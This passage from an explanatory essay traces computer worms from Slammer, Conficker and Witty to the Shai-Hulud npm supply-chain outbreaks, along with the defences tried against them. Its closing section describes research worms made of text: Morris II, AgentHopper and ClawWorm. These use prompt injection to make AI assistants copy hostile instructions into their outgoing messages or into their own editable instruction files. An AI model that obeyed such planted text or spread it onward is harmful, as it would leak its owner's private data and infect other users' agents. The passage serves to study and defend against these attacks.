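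The thirty-second figure is much less certain than the fifteen-minute one. It comes from rough estimates of bandwidth and delay, and the paper concedes that copies of the worm might interfere with each other in ways that are hard to analyse. But even if the true figure were five minutes, people could not respond in time.

The same paper also warned about worms that spread slowly. Such a worm could wait until an infected machine contacted another in the ordinary way, then travel with the legitimate data. Here c is low, but s can be close to 1 if everyone involved runs the same program. In November 2001, 5,800 machines at one large university used a popular file-sharing network to exchange data with about 9 million outside addresses. If the file-sharing program had contained a suitable flaw, a worm that had already infected the university's machines could have reached most of the outside ones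 within a month, without making any unusual connections. Some computers must have used more than one of the 9 million addresses, and some probably ran other versions of the program. A defence that looks for machines making too many connections would miss such a worm. The laboratory worms driven by language models are slow too, because working out each attack takes time.

### Slammer

The forecast of fast worms appeared in August 2002. Slammer started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch the previous summer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and were sure the true number was higher. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

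Slammer had no prepared list of addresses and guessed them at random, as Code Red did. Its author made mistakes in the random-number generator that kept many copies from ever trying large parts of the Internet, but the copies started from different points and together still covered it. Slammer was faster because each infected machine tried more addresses per second. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. It made about a hundred such attempts at once, but most of them were waiting at any given time. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its Internet connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine averaged 4,000 attempts per second, compared with about six for Code Red.

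In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, an earlier report on the outbreak, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the infected population at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and that each copy infected about seven machines per minute. With 4,000 attempts per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, however, this rate, K, would be only about four per minute. A K of seven would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines, which is possible because 75,000 was a minimum.

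After about three minutes, the worm was making more than 55 million attempts per second worldwide, but it was spreading more slowly than the model predicted. If 75,000 machines had kept up the early average rate, they would have made 300 million attempts per second. The networks could not carry that much traffic, so copies of the worm were competing for bandwidth.

The worm's traffic filled the connections of infected sites and crashed routers. Emergency-call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals, part of Bank of America's cash-machine network failed, and airlines cancelled flights. The worm contained no instructions to damage anything. One that did, or one that attacked more widely used software, would probably have done far more harm.

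Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's packets. Conditions for filtering were nearly ideal, because the packets were easy to recognise and, unlike Code Red's, used a port that carried almost no important traffic. But the filters only relieved the congestion, because the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine long before the first filters went up.

In a February column, Bradner (2003) wrote that Slammer had shown even Staniford and his colleagues to be too conservative about speed. This is fair for their Warhol worm, which they imagined making 100 attempts per second, using a prepared list, and spreading in fifteen minutes. Slammer had no list or coordination, but it spread faster because it made forty times as many attempts per second. Their flash worm would still have been much faster than Slammer.

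A high c also makes up for a low s. Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to write random-scanning worms for software that ran on fewer than about 20,000 machines, because the chance of hitting one was so small. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. Running unusual software therefore gave less protection against worms than it had before.

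### How quickly defenders must act

The equation so far has no defenders in it. Suppose they remove infected machines at a rate μ, which means that a machine stays infected for 1/μ hours on average. Removal here includes anything that stops the machine from infecting others, such as disconnecting it. The equation becomes

da/dt = K·a(1 − a) − μ·a

At the start of an outbreak, a is tiny and 1 − a is almost 1, so the right-hand side is close to (K − μ)·a. The outbreak grows if K is larger than μ and dies out if K is smaller. Since K/μ is the number of machines each infected machine infects before its removal, this is the rule that an outbreak dies out if each infected machine infects fewer than one other.

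For Code Red, K was 1.8 per hour, so defenders had to remove infected machines within 1/1.8 hours on average, or about 33 minutes. If they took an hour on average and cleaned machines without patching them, the outbreak would level off with 44 per cent of the vulnerable machines infected at any one time. After two weeks of patching, the limit would have risen to about 86 minutes.

For Slammer, the limit was around ten seconds. If the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, K was about 0.08 per second and the limit was about 12 seconds. But the other published figure, seven new victims per minute, gives a limit of 8.6 seconds and a doubling time of 6 seconds. The 8.5 seconds seems to be the average time one copy took to find one victim, which is longer than the doubling time because new victims start infecting others before that time is up. The same researchers' doubling time of 37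 minutes for Code Red looks like the same mistake, which would explain why it is longer than the 23 minutes calculated above. Whichever Slammer figure is right, nobody could remove machines that fast by hand.

Researchers had known about this threshold since at least 1991, when Kephart and White found that limited defences could control a computer virus as long as its infection rate stayed below a critical value. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues argue that this finding is little reassurance against worms, because worms had raised K by orders of magnitude while μ had stayed about the same.

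### Blocking a worm automatically

In 2002 experts typically learned of a new worm from a few mailing lists, which took hours at best. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could shut down those lists while releasing the worm. They proposed a centre, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control, that would run sensors across the Internet, analyse new worms and send out descriptions that machines could use to block them. The plan left some questions open, including who would control the blocking software and who would pay when it blocked the wrong traffic. They also suggested that the centre keep some findings private, because attackers would read whatever it published.

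*Internet Quarantine* tested how well automatic blocking could work, regardless of who ran it. Because of the threshold, defenders in its simulations who blocked infected machines by address had only 20 minutes to react to a worm like Code Red. The simulated worm made ten attempts per second, somewhat more than the real one, so its K was about three per hour and 1/K was 20 minutes. Defenders who used signature filters had two hours, because they only needed to start filtering before the exponential growth in infections became steep.

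Faster worms leave less time for either method. At 100 attempts per second, defenders had three minutes to block by address, or 18 minutes to filter by signature, if they were to hold the worm to ten per cent of the vulnerable machines. At 1,000 attempts per second, signature filters had to be working within two minutes. That worm would have a K of about five per minute, fairly close to Slammer's, so the simulation gives a rough idea of what stopping Slammer would have required.

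Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that every machine takes part and placed the filters on a map of the real Internet, using the locations of the machines that Code Red had infected. When three quarters of customer networks, such as those of companies and universities, filtered their own traffic within two hours, the worm still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 20 largest Internet providers limited it to a minority of the vulnerable machines, and filters at the 40 largest limited it to less than 5 per cent. Filtering at the big providers worked much better because they carry other networks' traffic, and the ten largest alone were on almost 90 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines.

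Even this failed against faster worms. With filters at the 100 largest providers, a worm making 100 attempts per second still infected at least 18 per cent of the vulnerable machines in a day, no matter how quickly the filters started. They covered all but about 0.3 per cent of the paths, but the worm spread along the rest. Nothing in the simulation cleaned infected machines, so μ was zero, and then any K above zero lets an outbreak go on growing. Filters at the providers could buy time, but somebody still had to use that time to remove the worm. (The simulations stopped after 24 hours because Moore and colleagues thought specialists would need at least that long to produce a cure.)

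These results cast doubt on whether filters inside the network would ever be enough. Even if the technology had existed, it would have been hard to persuade dozens of competing companies in many countries to install the same filters, and to trust the same warnings within minutes.

### Vigilante

The other option was to let vulnerable machines protect themselves. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) built *Vigilante*, a system in which some machines detect a new worm and warn the rest, and each machine checks the warning for itself.

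The detectors run decoy copies of common programs. A machine that has no use for a database can run a decoy database in a sandbox. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it, so almost anything that arrives is suspicious. The decoy marks all data from the network and anything computed from it. If the program is about to run marked data as code, or use marked data to choose which instruction to run next, somebody is probably attacking it. This method works against zero-days because it doesn't require knowing about the flaw in advance.

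The detector then sends an alert containing the messages that caused the trouble. Attackers could exploit such a system by sending false alerts that make machines block legitimate traffic. Vigilante therefore has every recipient repeat the attack on its own software inside a sandbox, with a harmless signal in place of the worm's instructions. If the signal appears, the flaw is real, regardless of who sent the alert. A false alert cannot pass this check, though some real attacks might fail it, for instance if they depended on exact timing.

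Finally, the recipient works out which features of the messages triggered the flaw in its program, and blocks any message that has them. Because the filter checks for these features rather than the worm's code, it also stops a worm that keeps changing its appearance, which an ordinary signature might miss. According to Costa and colleagues, the filter for Slammer stopped every possible variant of the attack. Modified attacks could have got past the filters for Code Red and Blaster.

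They tested the prototype with all three worms. In a chain of five machines, the last machine finished checking the alert 79 milliseconds after Slammer reached the detector. The same process took 305 milliseconds for Blaster and about three seconds for Code Red. Generating a filter took another 24 milliseconds for Slammer and 3.4 seconds for Code Red, though a machine could pause the vulnerable program in the meantime. The filters added about 2 per cent at most to the processor load.

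They had to simulate the Internet as a whole. Their model had 500,000 machines and delayed and dropped packets at rates based on measurements from the day of the Slammer outbreak. When only one in a thousand susceptible machines was a detector, each of the three worms infected less than 5 per cent of the vulnerable machines, even if infected machines flooded their neighbours with false alerts.

A rough calculation shows why one detector in a thousand was enough. A worm that picks targets at random will find about a thousand susceptible machines before it hits a detector. For Slammer, that is a little over one per cent of the 75,000 machines. The alert then took about 2.5 seconds to reach nearly everyone, and in that time Slammer could grow by only about a third.

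The results got worse when Costa and colleagues made the worm eight times as fast as Slammer, made each check take a full second, or started the worm with 10,000 infected machines, 13 per cent of the susceptible machines in the simulation. They described these settings as an order of magnitude worse than any real worm, which was true in 2005. But Staniford and colleagues had warned that an attacker could use a prepared list to start a worm from 10,000 machines. Costa and colleagues left flash worms for later study.

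Vigilante was strong against discovery because it turned the first attack on a detector into protection for everyone else within seconds, even if the flaw had been unknown. It was weaker against adaptation. Each alert covers one way into one program, so a worm that attacked every machine differently would set off many alerts, most of which would protect few other machines. The simulation also assumed that the worm's targeting took no account of where the detectors were, so the worm would sooner or later reach one. An attacker who prepared for the system would try to find the detectors first and leave them off the target list, and Conficker's developers soon showed how closely attackers could follow the defenders' work. Costa and colleagues hoped to make avoidance impractical by spreading many detectors across the network, but they did not test Vigilante against a worm designed to avoid them.

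## Conficker: a worm whose authors answered the defenders

Slammer infected nearly every machine it could within ten minutes, so its author had no chance to improve it. Conficker, which appeared on 20 November 2008, spread for months. By the following April its unidentified authors had released four more versions, several of them in response to something the defenders had just done.

Conficker got in through a buffer overflow in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. Chinese hackers were reportedly selling an exploit for it in September 2008, for $37.80. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October, outside its usual monthly schedule, and warned that someone might build a worm. Conficker arrived after the patch, but in January the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers were still unpatched. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review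 for the US Department of Homeland Security, indicates how fast the worm spread at first. At six in the evening on 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing the sensors of the research institute SRI International, most of them carrying older malware. By nine the next morning, the number had risen to 115,000 an hour.

### A race to register the same names

An author who wants to send a worm new instructions needs a place where infected machines can look for them. Earlier botnets mostly used a few fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker A, the first version, calculated 250 new domain names every day and tried them every three hours. The calculation started from the date, which each machine read from a popular website in case its own clock was wrong, so every machine produced the same list. The authors could run the same calculation, register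 any one of the names and leave an update there. To prevent this, defenders would have to block a new list every day.

Anyone who had captured and understood the worm could calculate the domain names too. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, calculated them months ahead for SRI and registered some to count the infected machines that contacted them. Symantec pointed out that this weakness was inherent in the method, because many of the names on each list were unregistered and a stranger could use one to take over the whole botnet.

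The worm's authors had foreseen that. They signed each update with a private key, and every copy of the worm carried the matching public key and discarded any file without a valid signature. This was the public-key method that Cerf regretted leaving out of the Internet's own protocols. Defenders who owned a name could therefore monitor the infected machines but not control them.

Version B followed on 29 December with a different daily list. It carried its own copy of a database of IP address locations, which version A had to download. Version A had spread less well after the database's owner moved the file. Version B could also spread on USB sticks and by trying about 240 common passwords on shared folders, so installing Microsoft's patch was no longer enough to keep it out.

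In January 2009 a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 of the worm's domain names a day, at first with its own money. Others in the effort considered this unsustainable, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology written for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. A few months earlier the security firm FireEye had used the same method to take the spam botnet Srizbi from its operators, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford the names, and the operators got their botnet back.

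The defenders needed help from the registries, which each manage all the domain names with a particular ending. A registry can block a name without anyone buying it. Only three companies ran the five endings that Conficker A used, and they agreed to help at a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February with ICANN, the FBI and security researchers. ICANN waived its fees. Conficker B also used .cn, so the defenders needed help from the Chinese authorities, who agreed faster than the Americans had expected.

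On 12 February Microsoft announced the partnership, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's authors. By then the group had registered every domain name the worm would try over the next ten days. It pointed the names at sinkholes, servers that record which machines connect and send nothing back.

### From 250 names to 50,000

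Four days later SRI received a new version, B++. Porras and colleagues at first took it for a repackaged B, because it calculated the same names. The authors had changed only 3 of B's 297 routines but added about 39. Some of the new routines let them send a signed program straight to an infected machine from anywhere on the Internet, without using the daily names.

Conficker C began to spread on 4 March. (Microsoft called it D, having already used C for B++.) In *Conficker C Analysis* (2009), Porras and colleagues estimated that as little as 15 per cent of B's code survived unchanged. From 1 April, each machine running C would calculate 50,000 domain names a day and try 500 of them, picked at random. The names were spread over 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries.

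This made the defenders' job 200 times as large, but it also made it harder for the authors to update the worm. With Conficker A, one registered name could reach every infected machine that was online. A machine running C tried only one name in a hundred each day, so an update at a single name would reach about 1 per cent of the machines in a day. To reach half of them in a day, the authors would have needed about 70 unblocked names.

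They could probably accept this because C had another way to receive updates. Infected machines searched for each other across the Internet and passed on any file with a valid signature, so an update that reached a few machines could spread to the rest. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy, meant to exhaust them while the authors relied on this peer-to-peer contact. The authors took special care to disguise the peer-to-peer code, and SRI published its full reconstruction, *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation*, only in September. But that doesn't settle whether the long lists were a decoy or a second attempt at the original plan.

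Conficker's authors were plainly following security research. Conficker B signed its updates using MD6, a method for computing a file's digital fingerprint that Ron Rivest's group at MIT had published only weeks earlier. The group's program contained a buffer overflow, which the group quietly corrected in January. Conficker C included the identical correction, even though nobody could have used the flaw to take over the infected machines.

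### Persuading a hundred countries

The Working Group had about three weeks to get C's domain names blocked before 1 April. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the country registries. As SecurityWeek explained, most have no formal relationship with ICANN and answer to their own national laws. Some refused to block names without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Still, the vast majority cooperated. It helped that some companies ran several registries. Afilias, which was already blocking .info names, also managed names for about a dozen countries, including India and Honduras.

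Conficker generated so many domain names that some already belonged to someone. It was due to contact an address owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March, and the traffic from millions of machines could have shut down the airline's website. Southwest redirected the address to a sinkhole in time. Registries sometimes took down a legitimate site by mistake, and the working group restored it once the owner complained. No regulator supervised this work. The Rendon Group defends it as essential to containing the botnet. That defence is fair given the deadline, though it is easier to accept because the mistakes were few and quickly corrected.

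Members of the effort also had to share their lists and plans widely while keeping them from the worm's author. Blocking domain names in a hundred countries required many people, and by late March at least 300 were on the main mailing list. Some members worried that the worm's author was one of them. They moved the sensitive work to smaller groups, which then did not always tell one another what they were doing.

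Because the group had to block every name every day, a single clerical error could also let the worm upgrade. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register a name it should have, and machines running B fetched C through it. The Rendon Group mentions two missed names in one place and three in another. The third may explain the first upgrades, around 5 March. In all, nearly a million machines moved to C, and one member of the group wrote to the others that they had lost the battle.

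Nothing happened on 1 April, although much of the press had expected a catastrophe. The group had blocked the day's domain names. Piscitello thinks the worm's authors blundered by writing the date into the code, because the defenders then knew exactly how long they had.

Six days later the authors sent out another version directly from one infected machine to another, so blocking domain names did not stop it. It installed a program that sent spam and another that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software, and it deleted itself on 3 May. By the time the Rendon Group finished its review, the authors had done nothing more.

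### Control without a cure

Nearly all the members whom the Rendon Group interviewed said they had kept the authors from controlling the botnet. This is largely true for versions A and B, as millions of machines kept checking for instructions at addresses that the defenders held. It is less true for C, because the authors sent instructions to machines infected with C in April and could presumably have done so again. But C was a much smaller problem, and the number of addresses with C infections fell from over a million in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December.

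The Rendon Group interviewed only fifteen people, all from the Working Group, and let them comment on the draft, so its verdict is probably generous. Some of them doubted their own success and thought a truly determined author would have found and exploited a gap in the registrations. Nobody knows why the worm's authors stopped. The publicity may have scared them off, or they may never have planned anything bigger than renting out the machines.

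The defenders failed to remove the worm. A year after its release, the Rendon Group estimated that between five and thirteen million computers had A or B. Porras and colleagues had earlier estimated fewer than four million active infections and thought the figures in the press were too high. Such counts are unreliable because one computer may use several addresses over a few weeks, and a whole office may share one. Still, all of these estimates put the worm on millions of machines.

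Blocking domain names did not clean infected machines or stop them from infecting others. In May 2009 Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that had already been cleaned. The owners of infected machines were often the people least likely to install updates. Many used counterfeit copies of Windows and avoided Microsoft's update service. Later versions of the worm switched off automatic updates and blocked security companies' websites. An infected USB stick could also reinfect a cleaned machine, as happened with computers attached to hospital equipment.

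The sinkholes supplied the addresses of infected machines, but usually only an Internet provider can match an address to a customer. The Working Group approached providers through personal contacts, not very systematically, and there was no money to clean machines across the whole Internet. Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar, who later led the group, complained that the law was also an obstacle. A rule against running programs on other people's computers without permission stopped defenders from sending out a cure. One member thought removing the worm had been impossible from the start.

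Governments played a small part. The US government paid for SRI's research, and police from several countries followed the mailing lists, but one member described the US government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Other members did not want it to lead, partly because that would have made cooperation with other countries more political.

The volunteers also had to keep blocking tens of thousands of names a day for as long as the infected machines existed, and some country registries gave up on Conficker C's names. Piscitello concluded that the method does not scale. The worm's authors could lengthen the list by changing their program, and each time the defenders had to win over more organisations. The Rendon Group asked several of the volunteers whether they could have handled two such worms at once, and their answers differed. One said that the crime program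 Zeus had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

### Witty

Conficker's authors did much of their planning during the outbreak, whereas Witty's author did it all before the worm's release on 19 March 2004. Witty attacked security products from Internet Security Systems (ISS) that inspected network traffic, using a buffer overflow in their code for reading chat messages. Only people who had bought this extra protection could catch the worm. Like Slammer, it fitted in a single packet and needed no reply. It infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. Slammer's packets were easy to filter, but Witty varied the length and destination port of its packets. After every 20,000 packets, it also tried to overwrite part of a disk.

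In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) worked out a lot about the Witty worm from a small sample of its traffic. They used two network telescopes, which are large blocks of unused addresses whose operators record any traffic that arrives. Each telescope covered 1/256 of the Internet's addresses.

The worm picked its targets with a simple random-number generator, in which each number determines the next. Every packet revealed parts of four consecutive numbers. Kumar and colleagues tried all 65,536 possibilities for the hidden half of the first number and kept the one that matched the visible parts of the next two. They could therefore recover the generator's state from a single packet and calculate what that copy of the worm would send until it restarted the generator.

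The worm restarted it using the time since the computer had last been switched on, so the researchers could also tell when many of the victims had last rebooted. A group of 135 infected machines at one US military base had all rebooted 29 days before the outbreak, and 110 of them were sending out copies of the worm within ten seconds of its start.

Random guessing could not have found them so quickly. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the author had used a prepared list of victims, a tactic Staniford and colleagues had warned about in 2002. They considered whether monitoring traffic for many addresses at once had exposed the machines sooner than others, but rejected this explanation because a significant number had begun sending before any copy of the worm reached their part of the network. Even a short list like this one saves a worm a lot of time, because an outbreak growing exponentially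 takes as long to go from one machine to 110 as from 110 to about 12,000.

They also found the machine that had launched the worm. It was running a different program from the others, and they gave the police its address, at a European Internet provider. They speculate that the worm's author was an ISS insider who knew that the base used ISS products and, given how fast the worm was written, had probably known about the flaw in advance. This fits the evidence but does not identify anyone.

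Despite this preparation, Witty's author made a basic mistake. Textbooks recommend using only the first part of each number from this type of random number generator, because the rest is less random. The author followed this advice where it didn't apply, so the worm skipped a tenth of the Internet's addresses.

### Misleading a detector that learns

Attackers can also prepare for automatic defences. Fast worms leave people no time to write signatures by hand, so from 2003 researchers built programs that learned them. Such a program looks for patterns that are common in a pool of attacks and rare in a pool of ordinary traffic. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song extended this to worms that change their appearance with every copy. An exploit usually works only if some fragments stay the same, and their program searched for several such fragments at once.

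In *Paragraph*, the same researchers (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) then took the attacker's side and asked what happens if the worm's author knows how the program learns. The program learns from attacks that the worm's author writes, so an author who chooses them carefully can keep it from finding a good signature or make it take much longer. A bad signature may miss the worm or block ordinary traffic.

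A better learning program would not fully solve this. According to the slides for *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008), the paper establishes lower bounds on how quickly any program that learns by extracting patterns can reach the right signature against such an attacker. The program may still find the signature eventually, but against a worm as fast as Slammer, finding it late could be as bad as not finding it at all.

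A more promising defence gives the attacker less influence over what the defender learns. Vigilante derived its filters from how an attack took control of a program, so it did not have to infer from samples which features mattered. This takes more work, whereas learned patterns were attractive because a computer can find and match them with little processing.

### People on both sides

In these cases, people did all the anticipating. A machine running Conficker A in March 2009 was still calculating its 250 domain names a day, although the defenders had blocked them. Nothing in the worm could detect that this was useless or devise another way to reach its authors. They had to learn about the Working Group, write a new version and find an opening to deliver it. Similarly, no copy of Witty could detect that it was missing a tenth of the Internet, and its author had no time to correct it.

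Conficker's authors were skilled and quick, but C still came out about three weeks after Microsoft announced the Working Group, which gave the defenders time to respond. SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) dates its description of B++ to 18 February, two days after SRI received the program, and its description of C to 8 March, two days after a member of the group found it. Several members told the Rendon Group that an analysis that took six months would have come far too late. Many members worked on Conficker on nights and weekends alongside full-time jobs, and they could keep up partly because their opponents also had to write each new version by hand.

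## Shai-Hulud and worms that spread through trusted channels

Shai-Hulud, a worm named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. It arrived in new versions of packages that people already used, published from the accounts of the packages' own developers. Unlike Conficker, which first spread through a flaw in Windows, it did not need a flaw in its victims' software.

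### How a package carries a worm

Programmers usually build on packages, which are pieces of code that others have published. Many packages depend on further packages, so installing one can bring in code from dozens of strangers. npm also lets a package run commands on the computer during installation. To publish a new version, a developer needs a credential, often a token, which is a long string of characters that works like a password. A program can use a token with nobody present.

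*Mini Shai-Hulud*, an analysis by the security company Akamai, describes the worm's basic method. The worm stole a token, listed every package it could publish with that token, added its own code to them and published new versions. When another developer installed one of these, the worm searched that developer's computer for tokens and repeated the cycle.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that the worm also collected credentials for GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, and for the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The worm sent these to the attacker and, as NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reports, uploaded them to a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud, where other criminals could have read them.

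Morris's worm found new targets by reading lists of trusted machines, and Shai-Hulud did much the same with lists of packages. Its victims downloaded it from a registry they used every day, so it did not have to scan the Internet.

### A year of outbreaks

The first outbreak began with the package @ctrl/tinycolor. On 23 September 2025, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* put the number of infected packages at over 180, while CISA's alert of the same day put it at over 500. The two agencies were probably counting different things, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* lists 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions of them. According to CERT/CC, the alleged victims included the security company CrowdStrike.

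GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected versions and blocked uploads of the worm. CISA told organisations to check which packages their software depended on and to replace their developers' credentials. Removing the packages did not invalidate the credentials that the attacker already had. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* pointed out in December that an attacker who holds back some stolen tokens can start a new campaign weeks or months later.

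By then Shai-Hulud had already returned, infecting packages from Zapier, PostHog, AsyncAPI, Postman and other companies and projects from 24 November, according to the incident-tracking site BeyondMachines. WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), a warning from the government of Western Australia, called the new variant destructive, and Akamai says it could wipe data. GitHub had announced in September that it would gradually retire npm's older tokens, but the attack apparently came before the deadline for revoking them, according to manuelberrueta's notes, *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

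*Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (The Hacker News, February 2026) reported on at least 19 packages that copied Shai-Hulud's methods. Several had names that someone might type by mistake, such as "suport-color". The code that spread the worm waited two to four days after installation, long enough to outlast a quick sandbox test.

The next large outbreak, on 11 May 2026, began without a stolen credential. TanStack, a widely used collection of packages for building websites, published its releases through an automated build system at GitHub. A mistake in the settings let a change proposed by a stranger write to a store of files that the release process later reused, and the attackers planted code there. Eight hours later, a maintainer approved an ordinary change, and the release process ran the planted code, which used the normal procedure to obtain npm's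 permission to publish. The worm then infected packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch.

A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the May attack. The next day, new GitHub repositories appeared to contain the worm's source code, so other people could be behind any later outbreaks.

The May version also made it dangerous to revoke a stolen token, which is the standard response. The worm left a program running in the background that deleted everything in the user's home directory if the token stopped working, so victims had to find and stop that program before revoking the token. The worm also added itself to the settings of two programming tools, Claude Code and VS Code, where it survived the removal of the infected package.

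On 19 May the attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. Their main target this time was antv, a family of packages for drawing charts. Developers had to go back to versions from before 18 May and replace any credentials the worm might have read. OpenAI was among the companies that confirmed they were exposed during the campaign. Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached, though one of the affected packages normally has about 10 million downloads a month.

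A variant called ChainDrop followed in August, after attackers broke into GitHub accounts tied to popular libraries such as Keyv and Cacheable. Reported counts again differ. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported over 400 packages. Eleven days later, Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, gave 444, but TechRadar's headline was *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. TechRadar's figure may include several versions of each package. The two billion installs measure the packages' normal popularity and are a poor guide to how many people installed an infected version.

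In September 2026 the security company Aikido found the May worm in four more packages, 111 days after its last appearance. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the packages had got past npm's malware scanning. Four packages make a small outbreak, but missing a worm that researchers had already documented is a poor result for a scanner. GitHub says it cannot simply make the scanner stricter. Developers publish over 30,000 packages a day on npm, and hundreds contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection before GitHub acts on it, and wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of packages would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases a day.

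### Why patching does not help

A patch fixes a flaw, but npm was working as intended when it installed Shai-Hulud. It delivered the newest version of a package, published with a valid credential, to somebody who had requested it. Correcting TanStack's settings would have closed the route the attackers used on 11 May, but it would not have protected the people who installed the infected packages afterwards. Installing updates promptly protected well against Conficker, but it made people more likely to be infected by this worm.

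The threshold for an outbreak still applies if one counts only the people who can publish packages. Anyone who installs an infected version may lose secrets, but the worm can spread only from those who hold a publishing credential. Suppose one developer's infected packages reach 400 computers before npm removes them, and one computer in a hundred can publish other packages. The worm then reaches four new publishers, and the outbreak grows. If nine in ten users wait a week before installing anything new, the packages reach only 40 computers and an average of 0.4 new publishers, and the outbreak dies out.

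Short-lived credentials reduce the number of computers from which the worm can spread. An ordinary token may sit in a file for months. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* includes trusted publishing, which replaces that token. The build system proves to npm which project it is working for and receives a credential that soon expires, so a worm on a developer's laptop finds no npm token to steal. The plan also includes tokens that work only for particular packages.

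The May outbreak got around this defence because the worm ran inside the build system and requested the short-lived credential from there. The infected release carried a valid attestation, a signed record of which build system produced it, because TanStack's build system had in fact produced it. Authentication would have failed against the 1988 worm for the same reason. Trusted publishing still removes the easiest route of attack, but it makes the build system a more valuable target, so maintainers have to protect that system accordingly.

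Stronger login makes it harder to take over a developer's account. A week before the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, attackers tricked the developer Josh Junon with a fake email from npm's support staff and put malware into 18 packages with over 2.5 billion downloads a week. A fake login page can capture a one-time code and pass it to the real site. GitHub is therefore moving users to FIDO, as iTnews' *GitHub acts on npm security after Shai-Hulud worm attack* explains. With FIDO, the user's device checks which site sent the login request before it responds, so a fake page gets nothing useful. But a worm with a working token doesn't need to log in, so this measure does little until the old tokens stop working.

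Users can reduce their own risk by delaying adoption of new versions, without waiting for npm or anyone else to act. One expert quoted in *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* recommends an "incubation period" before installing the latest version of a package, so that others have time to discover problems. This works even if everybody waits, as long as security companies keep inspecting new packages. However, waiting lengthens the patch gap for real security fixes. Users could exempt urgent fixes from the delay, but an attacker could then label an infected version as urgent. A delay of a few days seems worth it for most packages, because most new versions fix nothing urgent.

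### Worms made of text

Shai-Hulud exploited people's trust in a publisher. AI assistants have a similar weakness, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. It can follow a sentence in an email as if it were an instruction from its owner, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the sentence also makes the assistant copy it into its own messages, it becomes a worm. Such a worm attacks the model itself, unlike Guan and colleagues' worm, which uses a model to attack other machines. Researchers have made these worms spread well only on test systems.

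In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, an early worm that spread between AI email assistants. It targeted assistants that save incoming messages and look up related ones when drafting a reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it worked. The assistant stores the attacker's message without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. Later, while writing to somebody else, it retrieves the message, copies the text into the new email and adds private details from its owner's correspondence. The recipient's assistant then stores that email.

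Cohen and his colleagues tested this with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five emails from an infected assistant compromised another assistant. At that rate, the worm keeps spreading if each infected assistant writes to more than five vulnerable ones before somebody cleans it. The test showed that such a worm is feasible, but it depended on assistants that store, retrieve and send text automatically.

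Another demonstration, AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through the repositories where programmers keep their shared code, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026).

### ClawWorm

Morris II relied on the assistant happening to retrieve the email that carried the worm. ClawWorm, first described in March 2026, instead changed the agent's standing instructions. It targeted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with over 40,000 active installations, which can run commands on its owner's computer and take part in group chats. OpenClaw starts each session by reading files of instructions that it can also edit. The worm's message looks like routine setup advice. An agent that copies the message into those files follows it after every restart and passes it on in its chats.

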